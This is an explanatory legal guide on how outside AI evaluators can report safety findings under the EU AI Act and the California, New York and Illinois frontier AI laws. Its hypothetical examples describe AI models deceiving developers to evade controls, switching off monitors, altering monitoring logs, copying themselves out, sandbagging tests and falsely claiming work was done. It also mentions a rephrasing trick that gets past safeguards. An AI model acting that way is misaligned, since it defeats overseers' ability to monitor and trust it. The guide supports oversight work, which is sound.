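# How outside AI evaluators can report safety concerns to regulators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

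## Outside evaluators and the laws on frontier AI developers

Outside evaluators are people and organisations that test or audit an AI model but are not employees of its developer. They may attack the model's safeguards, measure how much it helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, or check whether the developer follows its published safety rules. Developers of the most capable models now often include such tests in their risk assessments before a release. The results usually go back to the developer, and sometimes into a public report. A few governments have begun to regulate these developers directly, so an evaluator who concludes that a model is unsafe, or that its developer is breaking the law, can now also report this to a public authority.

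The relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws. The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable general models, whose providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They share most of their wording, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes them as a common regulatory template. Legislators wrote all four laws mainly to put duties on developers. The laws deal with outside evaluators only peripherally, so it takes some work to tell how they apply to a particular evaluator.

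### Four kinds of outside evaluator

Some evaluators work under contract to the developer, which often gives them a model before its release and normally binds them to confidentiality. They see things the public cannot, but they depend on the developer for access and perhaps for income.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to a staff member's, which can include internal documents, conversations with researchers and models that only employees use. This evaluator can notice that a safeguard described in a public document is not running. However, embedded evaluators are still not on the developer's payroll, which greatly affects their legal protection.

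Other evaluators work without the developer's involvement. They use the public product or the paid programming interface like any other customer, or download the model if its developer has released it. They have few obligations to the developer beyond its terms of service. However, they can examine the model in less depth, and they usually can't see its full reasoning traces or test a version with its safeguards removed.

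The EU is a partial exception to this last arrangement. Developers that sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its reasoning traces, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They need not give this access for a model that counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. A researcher whom no developer has hired may therefore still be able to examine a model closely by applying for access.

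Finally, a law may require the developer to hire an auditor. Only Illinois has created this role, which starts in 2028. The auditor mainly checks whether the company does what the law and its own safety documents require, rather than testing the model.

Whether an outside evaluator counts as independent depends on the definition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires evaluators to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and to reach their conclusions free from its control. It sets no percentage of income at which a contractor becomes dependent. A small firm that earns most of its revenue from one developer could fail this test, and so could an embedded evaluator who relies on the company's offices and equipment. Under the Illinois General Assembly's test for auditors, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial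 interest in the other, but the developer may pay for the work as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

One organisation can also fill several of these roles, for example by testing a model under contract in March and through the public interface in June. It then needs to know in which role it learned each fact, because the confidentiality duties apply to the contract work and may not cover the rest.

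### Who regulates whom

The table lists the authorities and dates. Under the state laws, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. A "covered employee" is a developer's employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents are a closed list of events that developers must report.

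| Law | Whom it regulates | Who receives reports | Who enforces | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for the most capable models) | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office, a part of the European Commission | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); Attorney General for covered employees | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
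| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration failures | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Attorney General; the Agency for registration failures | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

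The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

### The compute and revenue thresholds

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. A company can qualify as a frontier developer before training ends, since starting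 a run of that size is enough.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab with almost no sales of its own is therefore large if its parent company's revenue exceeded that amount.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about a new model, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. (Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind.) But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) points out that in New York, a smaller developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the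 Act, but the Act provides no enforcement against it. The penalty clauses in California and Illinois have the same gap. This matters to an evaluator deciding where to report a damning finding about a smaller developer, such as one with $200 million in revenue.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, but providers can contest that presumption. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the European Commission to make contesting it quick. They had assumed when drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. The EU rules have no revenue threshold, though the code lets small companies file less detailed reports. A model can therefore easily fall under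 the EU rules but none of the three state laws.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company counts as a large frontier developer, because developers often do not publish their exact training compute. In New York, DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed their disclosure statements, and the Illinois agency must do the same. California has no such register, but its thresholds match New York's, so a name on the New York list is good evidence that SB 53 also covers the company. A missing name is much weaker evidence that a company is not covered, since it may have failed to file.

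Some summaries of the New York law are out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law has a $100 million compute-cost requirement and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk, but the amended text contains neither. California's definitions may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the Legislature should update them.

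### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer in California or New York must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures its models and how it handles incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Illinois imposes the same duty from 2028.

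The other public document is the transparency report, due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include details such as the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way for people to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A developer may put all this in the "system card" that companies already tend to issue with a model. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

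Evaluators can check their findings against these documents. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, even if no law required it to make that particular commitment. A test result that means little on its own may therefore be important if the developer has published a commitment to stop at that result.

Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not require the developer to publish a transparency report. A contracted or embedded evaluator may therefore have a serious finding weeks before there is any public statement about the model to compare it with.

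In Europe, signatories of the code send the regulator, the AI Office, their safety framework and, before placing a model on the market, a detailed Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories should publish only high-level summaries of these documents, when needed to reduce risks, and that models no riskier than ones already judged safe are exempt.

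### Whether the laws require outside evaluation

California and New York do not require large developers to use third-party evaluators. Both require a large developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The developer must also disclose in each transparency report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. As the laws are written, a developer could answer "not at all" and comply. The disclosure still has some value, because an evaluator knows what work it did. If a company describes two days of light testing as a thorough external review, the evaluator is well placed to spot a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

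That reading of California covers only SB 53, and more rules may follow. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported in September that the governor had ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act, which is not law, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

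Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such state mandate according to Levi and colleagues. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. But Illinois, like California and New York, lets developers decide whether any outsider tests their models for dangerous capabilities.

The EU comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator. Under the code, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess the model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model no riskier than a reference model already judged safe. The second is for a signatory that searched early, for instance with a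 public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. That signatory must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. A signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify this to the AI Office in its Model Report. The effect of these rules depends on which providers have signed the code, since others may show compliance with the Act in some other way.

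### Four questions to ask of any channel

A government web form that accepts reports can look like a solution. Whether it is one for a particular evaluator depends on four separate things:

1. May this person use the channel?
2. Must the regulator read the report?
3. Can the regulator act on it?
4. Does the law protect the person who reports?

Under California's SB 53, any member of the public, including an outside evaluator, may report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. The Act provides that Cal OES "shall" review the reports that developers file and "may" review those from the public. Cal OES can pass a report on to other parts of government, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The Act's protection against retaliation covers only the developer's own covered employees, not outside evaluators.

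Now take a covered employee at the same company who has seen the same thing. This person may go straight to the Attorney General, who can sue, and the company may not retaliate. (Even here, SB 53 does not oblige the Attorney General to read the report.)

The answers differ because legislators assembled the channels from older parts that had other purposes. The incident form was designed for developers, who have a duty to report, and the public shares it. Cal OES manages emergencies, while the Attorney General handles lawsuits. Protection from retaliation comes from employment law, which focuses on employees, and California put its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code. New York put its Act in the general business law, and Davis Polk notes that the Act contains no whistleblower protections.

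Whether evaluators may report a concern, and whether they are protected if they do, therefore depends mostly on their own position, and can differ between two people with the same evidence. Whether an office must read the report, and whether it can act on it, depends on the office. An independent researcher with no contract may have little to fear from reporting, but little evidence beyond what is public. An embedded evaluator is likely to have more evidence that isn't public and more to fear from reporting it.

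## Which findings count as reportable under each law

An evaluator with a worrying result should first work out which kind of finding it is: an event that has already happened, such as an injury after a model escaped its developer's control; a risk that hasn't hurt anyone yet, which is what most tests find; or evidence that the developer broke a legal duty. One result can be two of these at once. For example, a test showing that a model gives serious help with weapons is evidence of a risk, and it is also evidence of a breach if the developer has told the public that the model can't do this.

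In California, New York and Illinois, the public can use the reporting form only for critical safety incidents, nearly all of which are events. Each state's Attorney General handles evidence of a breach, but none of the three Acts creates a form for the public to report one. The Acts also give outsiders no specific way to report a risk that involves neither an event nor a breach. Covered employees in California and Illinois may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but an outside evaluator is not an employee. New York's RAISE Act has no such rule. However, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the state's older whistleblower protections cover dangers to public health or safety, even to a single person. EU law requires providers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so evidence of a risk is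 often also evidence about a breach.

### The state definition of a critical safety incident

The California Legislature put four kinds of event on its list, and New York and Illinois copied them.

**Tampering with or theft of model weights.** Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Accessing, changing or copying them without permission is an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An evaluator who discovers that intruders have copied a frontier model therefore has no incident to report under this heading unless the theft has led to such harm.

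**Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** It is unclear from the wording of the Acts whether this covers harm below the thresholds for catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). Suppose someone uses a model to make a weapon that could have killed hundreds, and it kills three. On a strict reading, the risk has not materialised because the toll never passed 50. On a looser reading, the danger did materialise, and the three deaths are harm resulting from it.

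**Loss of control** is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and a minor injury to one person is enough. The Acts do not define "loss of control". A model that copies itself to an outside server but injures nobody does not meet this test.

**Deception of the developer.** This is the only kind that requires no harm. It has four conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.
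2. It did so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
4. The way it happened shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model that lies to a customer does not meet the first condition, because the customer is not the developer. A model that deliberately underperforms on a contractor's test is a harder case. The contractor isn't the developer either, but if the developer relies on the contractor's tests as part of its monitoring, deceiving the contractor may amount to deceiving the developer.

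The fourth condition excludes much ordinary misbehaviour. If a coding model falsely claims to have run a test so that it can finish a task sooner, it has deceived its developer and may have got past a check, but it has hardly raised the chance of 50 deaths. The evaluator has to explain the link to catastrophic risk, for example by showing that the model hid its actions from the system meant to stop it from escaping.

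### Why most test results do not qualify

Evaluators design tests to avoid hurting anyone, so a score on a test of biological or cyber capability doesn't qualify as any of the three kinds of incident that require harm, such as a death or injury. A dangerous capability isn't deception either, and the Institute for Law & AI identifies deception as the only case in which an increase in catastrophic risk is enough to require an incident report.

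When a test does concern deception, the evaluator has usually designed it to find out whether the model will deceive. For example, the evaluator might give the model a goal and an opportunity to switch off the system that monitors it. If the model switches the system off, the finding is important, but it is not an incident because the exclusion for evaluations applies.

There is a reasonable case for this exclusion. Developers run such tests all the time, and they would have a reason to run fewer if they had to file a report each time one succeeded. The regulator would also receive many reports of staged events in which nothing was at stake. But the exclusion also means that developers don't have to file incident reports on some of the best evidence about a model's tendency to deceive.

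But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and many evaluations have another purpose. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a long programming task to measure its skill, and the model, unprompted, alters the logs that the developer's monitoring system reads. Nobody designed that task to elicit deception, so on the wording of the Acts the exclusion does not apply, and the evaluator can report the event if it meets the other conditions.

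A developer might argue that any safety evaluation is designed to bring out bad behaviour. A test plan written before the run would help show what the evaluation was designed to do, so evaluators should keep theirs. An evaluator with access to a company's records can also search them for behaviour seen in a staged test. If the same behaviour appears in logs of ordinary work, those logs are evidence of a separate event that the exclusion doesn't cover.

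### The limits of catastrophic risk

Much of the state law depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, including the main ban on false statements. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. It covers only three kinds of conduct by a model:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
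- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The harm must also come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model might pose a risk of hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times without meeting this test. A risk of 49 deaths is also too small to qualify.

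The Institute also reads the definition as leaving out any cyberattack that a human directs. That reading may exclude slightly too much, because the wording concerns oversight, intervention and supervision. Someone who tells an AI agent to attack a power grid and then leaves it to run has directed the attack without supervising it. But a model that helps a human hacker step by step seems to fall outside the definition. This is a large gap, since helping a human attacker is one of the main cyber risks that evaluators test for.

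The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI foundation model. Because of this last exception, an evaluator measuring weapons-related help should compare the model with what people can find without AI. A study with a control group limited to ordinary search and textbooks is much better evidence than a collection of alarming answers.

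Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage in any of the three states. If a bad safety result reduces a developer's market value by $2 billion, that loss does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

### Differences between the state texts

California has two definitions of a critical safety incident, one in its Business and Professions Code and one in its Labor Code. The definitions differ in which models they cover and in whether property damage counts when someone steals or tampers with model weights.

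| Text | Models covered | Property damage from theft of or tampering with weights | What the definition is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Business and Professions Code | Frontier models | Does not count | Incident reports to Cal OES |
| California Labor Code | Foundation models of any size | Counts | Deciding who is a covered employee |
| New York General Business Law | Frontier models | Does not count | Incident reports to DIGIT |
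| Illinois Act | Frontier models | Does not count | Incident reports, and deciding who is a covered employee |

FindLaw's version of the Labor Code, listed as current on 1 January 2026, still has the wider wording. That wording affects which employees are covered, but doesn't expand what anyone can report to Cal OES. If a costly theft of model weights counts as an incident, a broad reading could cover any employee who works on information security, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Illinois uses the narrower definition both for reportable incidents and for employee coverage, so a security engineer there has a weaker claim to be covered.

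Evaluators can easily cite the wrong definition. The Institute's analysis uses the Labor Code list to explain what an incident is, but that list does not govern reports to Cal OES. An evaluator might, for example, mistakenly rely on it to report an expensive theft in which nobody was hurt.

All four texts do count property damage when it results from a catastrophic risk, but there the threshold is more than $1 billion.

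### Serious incidents and systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a critical safety incident is a "serious incident". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
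- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU threshold is much lower than the states'. One death is enough, whatever the model did to cause it, even indirectly. If a chatbot malfunctions and gives a patient advice that leads to a fatal overdose, that may be a serious incident in the EU but probably not an incident at all in California. The EU definition doesn't exclude evaluations, but it requires that one of the listed results has occurred, and a well-run test causes none of them.

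The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk. For those models, the Commission published a separate template for providers to report serious incidents that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

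An outsider can still prompt a provider to report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that signed the code of practice must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and must give third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to trigger the signatory's duty to report, so an evaluator who can show a plausible link doesn't have to prove causation.

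For findings without harm, the more useful term is "systemic risk". It has three elements:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
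3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that build on the model.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for systemic risk and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. A model that helps a human hacker step by step could therefore pose a systemic risk in the EU even if it falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

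The first element can be an obstacle, however. If a much weaker model has the same flaw, a provider can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Evaluators can check that argument by running the same test on an older or smaller model.

### How a harmless test can show an EU infringement

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity; and track, document and report serious incidents. A provider can breach any of the first three duties without anyone being harmed.

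Suppose an evaluator tests a released model and finds that a simple, well-known way of rephrasing forbidden requests gets past the safeguards in 60 of 100 attempts. No one is known to have misused the model this way, but the provider had a duty to attack its own model and reduce the risks it found. The AI Office would have good reason to ask whether the provider missed the technique in testing or found the weakness and left it unfixed.

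This test result would not prove an infringement. The duty is to assess and mitigate risks, and the Article sets no maximum failure rate for safeguards. The provider may also have other measures that the evaluator can't see, such as staff who review and close suspicious accounts. An evaluator has a stronger case if it names the duty, explains why the result suggests a breach, and admits what it couldn't check.

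The comparison is easier if the provider signed the code of practice, because the code turns these broad duties into more specific measures. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* links its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55 and its other two chapters to Article 53. An outsider may not know how providers that haven't signed the code show that they comply.

EU and state laws differ most clearly on cybersecurity. If an evaluator notices that hundreds of contractors can download a model's weights, that may be evidence of a breach of Article 55 even if no one has stolen anything. Under the state laws it would not be an incident, although it might show that the developer is not following its own framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights.

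The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out duties for providers of general-purpose models more widely. They must keep technical documentation up to date, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. An evaluator normally can't see the technical documentation, but one of those companies may tell it that the provider never mentioned a serious limitation the evaluator had reported. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but an evaluation will rarely produce evidence of whether they have done so.

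The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, did not change Articles 53 to 55 or the definitions of "serious incident" and "systemic risk", so older explanations of these terms are still usable.

### Unreleased models and internal use

It is less obvious that EU duties apply before a model is on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read alone, the definition would rule out most pre-release tests.

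The Commission's guidelines are broader. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that once a model qualifies, the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and through all later development. Article 55 itself refers to risks from a model's development. A finding about a model that its developer is preparing to sell in the EU is therefore relevant before release. A research prototype that the developer never intends to market is a more doubtful case.

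Models that only staff use raise a similar problem. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system, but only in the EU. On this reading, the rules probably cover an internal assistant that staff use in a Paris office. It is much less clear whether they cover one that only staff in San Francisco use.

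The state laws are simpler on this point, because their compute threshold applies whether or not people outside the company can use the model. The incident form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, so legislators clearly expected reports of incidents involving internal use.

### False statements and broken frameworks

A finding that isn't a critical safety incident may still show that the developer broke state law. The most promising grounds are that the developer made a false statement or failed to follow its own framework.

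All three Acts forbid a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. They also forbid a large frontier developer to mislead anyone about whether it has implemented and followed its framework. The ban isn't limited to formal safety documents, so its wording could also cover a blog post or an interview. But it covers only statements on these subjects, so it probably doesn't apply if a company exaggerates how well its model answers medical questions.

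An exception covers statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so the exception does not cover a statement the developer sincerely believed without reasonable grounds, or a defensible statement from a developer that knew it was misleading people.

The order of events therefore matters. Suppose an evaluator tells a developer on 3 March that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and on 20 March the developer publishes a report saying that no test found such an ability. The developer would struggle to call that statement reasonable. If the evaluator instead gets the result only in May, the March statement may have been reasonable when the developer made it. But if the developer repeats the claim in June, after reading the evaluator's report, that is a new statement made with knowledge of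 the result. Evaluators should keep a record of what they sent to the developer and when.

A developer's statement may also differ from an evaluator's finding because the developer added safeguards to the released version after the test, or because it found an error in the evaluator's method. Before alleging a false statement, the evaluator should check that the statement and the test concern the same version of the model, with the same safeguards.

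The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so it does not excuse a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain capability level without a particular safeguard, and the company releases one anyway, it has broken the law even if its managers sincerely thought the model was safe. But a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each required topic, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. The New York wording may lead companies to make commitments that outsiders can test.

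In Illinois, the framework duty starts in 2028, but the ban on false statements applies from 1 January 2027 because the General Assembly set no later date for it. Most large developers will already have published a framework for California. If one of them falsely claims in 2027 to be following its framework, Illinois can arguably treat the claim as a violation a year before it can clearly penalise the failure to follow the framework.

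### Four findings under the four laws

The table classifies four findings an outside evaluator might have. The entries on breaches of state law apply to large frontier developers, because only they face civil penalties for such breaches.

| Finding | EU AI Act | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Illinois, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in a pre-release test | Evidence of systemic risk; possible Article 55 breach if the provider fails to assess or mitigate it | Not an incident; a breach only if the developer misstates the risk or departs from its framework | Same as California | Same as California, but the framework duty starts in 2028 |
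| Weak safeguards in a released model | Possible Article 55 breach; a serious incident only if listed harm follows | Not an incident without qualifying harm; a breach if the safeguards fall short of the framework or of public claims | Same as California | Same as California, but the framework duty starts in 2028 |
| Deception found in logs of ordinary internal use | Evidence of systemic risk; possible Article 55 breach if the Act covers the internal model | An incident if the model deceived the developer to get past its controls and this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Same as California |
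| Published safety report that contradicts the evaluator's results | Possible breach of Article 53 or 55, which contain no general ban on misleading the public | A breach if the statement is material, concerns catastrophic risk and falls outside the good-faith exception | Same as California | Same as California |

The dangerous capability may become reportable under state law later. Once the developer releases the model, the evaluator can compare its results with the risk summaries in the transparency report. The developer's framework may apply before release, because it must also cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. In the EU, the evaluator does not have to wait for release or extensive internal use, because the duty to assess and mitigate risks already applies.

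Even actual misuse of a model with weak safeguards may not be reportable under the state laws. If criminals get past the safeguards and use the model to steal $2 million, the theft could count as serious harm to property in the EU, although the provider might dispute whether the model malfunctioned. In California, it would not be a critical safety incident because the amount is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody is injured.

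Deception in ordinary internal logs is the only one of the four that fits the states' public incident form. The evaluator still has to show that the model was doing real work at the time. Companies often mix tests into normal traffic so that a model can't tell the difference, so a log entry that looks like ordinary use may come from a test. If it was ordinary use and the event qualifies, the developer must report it too. Failing to report it on time is a separate violation, which the evaluator can raise with the Attorney General.

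A safety report that seems to contradict an evaluator's findings needs the closest reading. A developer might write that its model "does not significantly increase" the risk of a biological attack, while the evaluator found that the model helped novices complete several difficult steps. Both could be true if those steps are not the ones that usually stop an attacker. The evaluator has a much stronger case when the report makes a checkable claim that conflicts with the evidence. For example, the report might say that outside testers found no way past the safeguards, when the evaluator had told the company about one before the report came out.

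## Getting a finding to the EU AI Office

The AI Office has three channels for reports from outside, but none lets every evaluator report a breach of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. Anyone may use the Complaint Tool, but it does not cover those Articles. The Whistleblower Tool and the complaints channel under Article 89(2) accept reports of such breaches, but only from people or companies with a particular link to the provider.

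The table's channel descriptions come from the European Commission, and its response times are those reported in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

| | Whistleblower Tool | Complaint Tool | Article 89(2) channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Individuals "professionally connected" to a provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's general-purpose model |
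| Subject | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, and breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not Articles 53 to 55 | Articles 53 to 55 only |
| Anonymous? | Yes, if the person wishes | No | No |
| How to file | Online form with a secure inbox | Online form | Signed form sent by email |
| Response | Receipt within 7 working days, a decision on competence within 14, feedback within 3 months (exceptionally 6) | Reference number, no stated deadline | Reference number, no stated deadline |

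### The Complaint Tool

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain about an infringement to the relevant market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems on the market. This is usually a national body, but for some systems it is the AI Office, which takes complaints through a form called the Complaint Tool. Complainants need no professional link to the company, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a short guide from Latvia's central bank. Consumers, public-interest organisations and evaluation firms can therefore all file.

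According to the trade news site PPC Land, the tool covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. It also covers systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as YouTube and Google Search.

The tool therefore usually covers a frontier developer's own chatbot, which makes the exclusion of Articles 53 to 55 easy to miss. Whether the tool accepts a complaint depends on which rule the complaint is about. If a researcher finds that a chatbot exploits people in financial trouble and causes them significant harm, the researcher can complain, because the AI Act prohibits that practice for any AI system. If the researcher finds that the chatbot helps users make a nerve agent, the relevant rule is probably the provider's duty under Article 55 to mitigate systemic risk,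 and the tool does not accept complaints about that duty.

Complainants must give their name and contact details, describe the alleged infringement in detail and name the country where the incident occurred. The last requirement suits an event better than a test result, since a test run through an API may have no obvious country. The AI Office tells complainants if a complaint falls outside its remit. If the complainant agrees, the office may also pass the complaint to a national authority.

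### The channel for downstream providers

A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, such as a bank offering its customers an assistant that runs on a frontier model. Under Article 89(2), a downstream provider may complain that the model's provider has infringed any of Articles 53 to 55.

Testing a model does not make an evaluator a downstream provider, but an evaluation firm might qualify if, for instance, it sells a tool that uses the model to flag dangerous answers from other models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify, so the firm would have to show that it offers such a product. The channel covers only providers that have placed their models on the EU market, so it is poorly suited to a finding about an unreleased model.

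An evaluator that doesn't qualify to file a complaint can take its finding to a company that does. For example, if a simple rewording gets past a model's safeguards, a bank whose assistant runs on that model can repeat the test on the assistant and complain in its own name, with the evaluator's data as evidence. The evaluator must be free to share the result, so this route suits someone using public access better than someone under contract.

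The bank also has good reasons to refuse. It would be accusing a supplier it depends on, and PPC Land notes that the accused provider can get access to the file to defend itself. The provider will therefore probably see the name of any researcher mentioned in the evidence. The Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing it.

### The Whistleblower Tool

The AI Office launched the Whistleblower Tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and attach documents, then use the tool's secure inbox to read updates and answer questions without giving their names. The inbox is particularly useful for reports of test results, because the AI Office may need to ask which version of the model the evaluator used, what the prompts were and how many attempts failed.

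An evaluator can use the tool to report a serious danger even if it isn't a clear breach of the Act or they aren't sure which Article applies. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), an analysis by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, quotes the Commission as also welcoming information on other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. AIWI adds that whistleblowers don't need definite proof of a violation.

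AIWI says that under the tool's confidentiality policy, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI commented on the policies while the AI Office was drafting them, so it knows them well but isn't a detached observer. It also said it could not verify the protections in practice.

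If only two people ran a test, no anonymity policy can prevent a provider that sees the results from tracing them to those two people. According to AIWI, the AI Office gives advice on the reporting process, so an evaluator in this position could first describe the problem in general terms and ask how the Office would use the details.

### Who is "professionally connected" to a provider

This phrase comes from the Commission's description of the tool, and the AI Act does not define it. The Commission's FAQ gives the best guidance. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the relevant passage, which lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory bodies.

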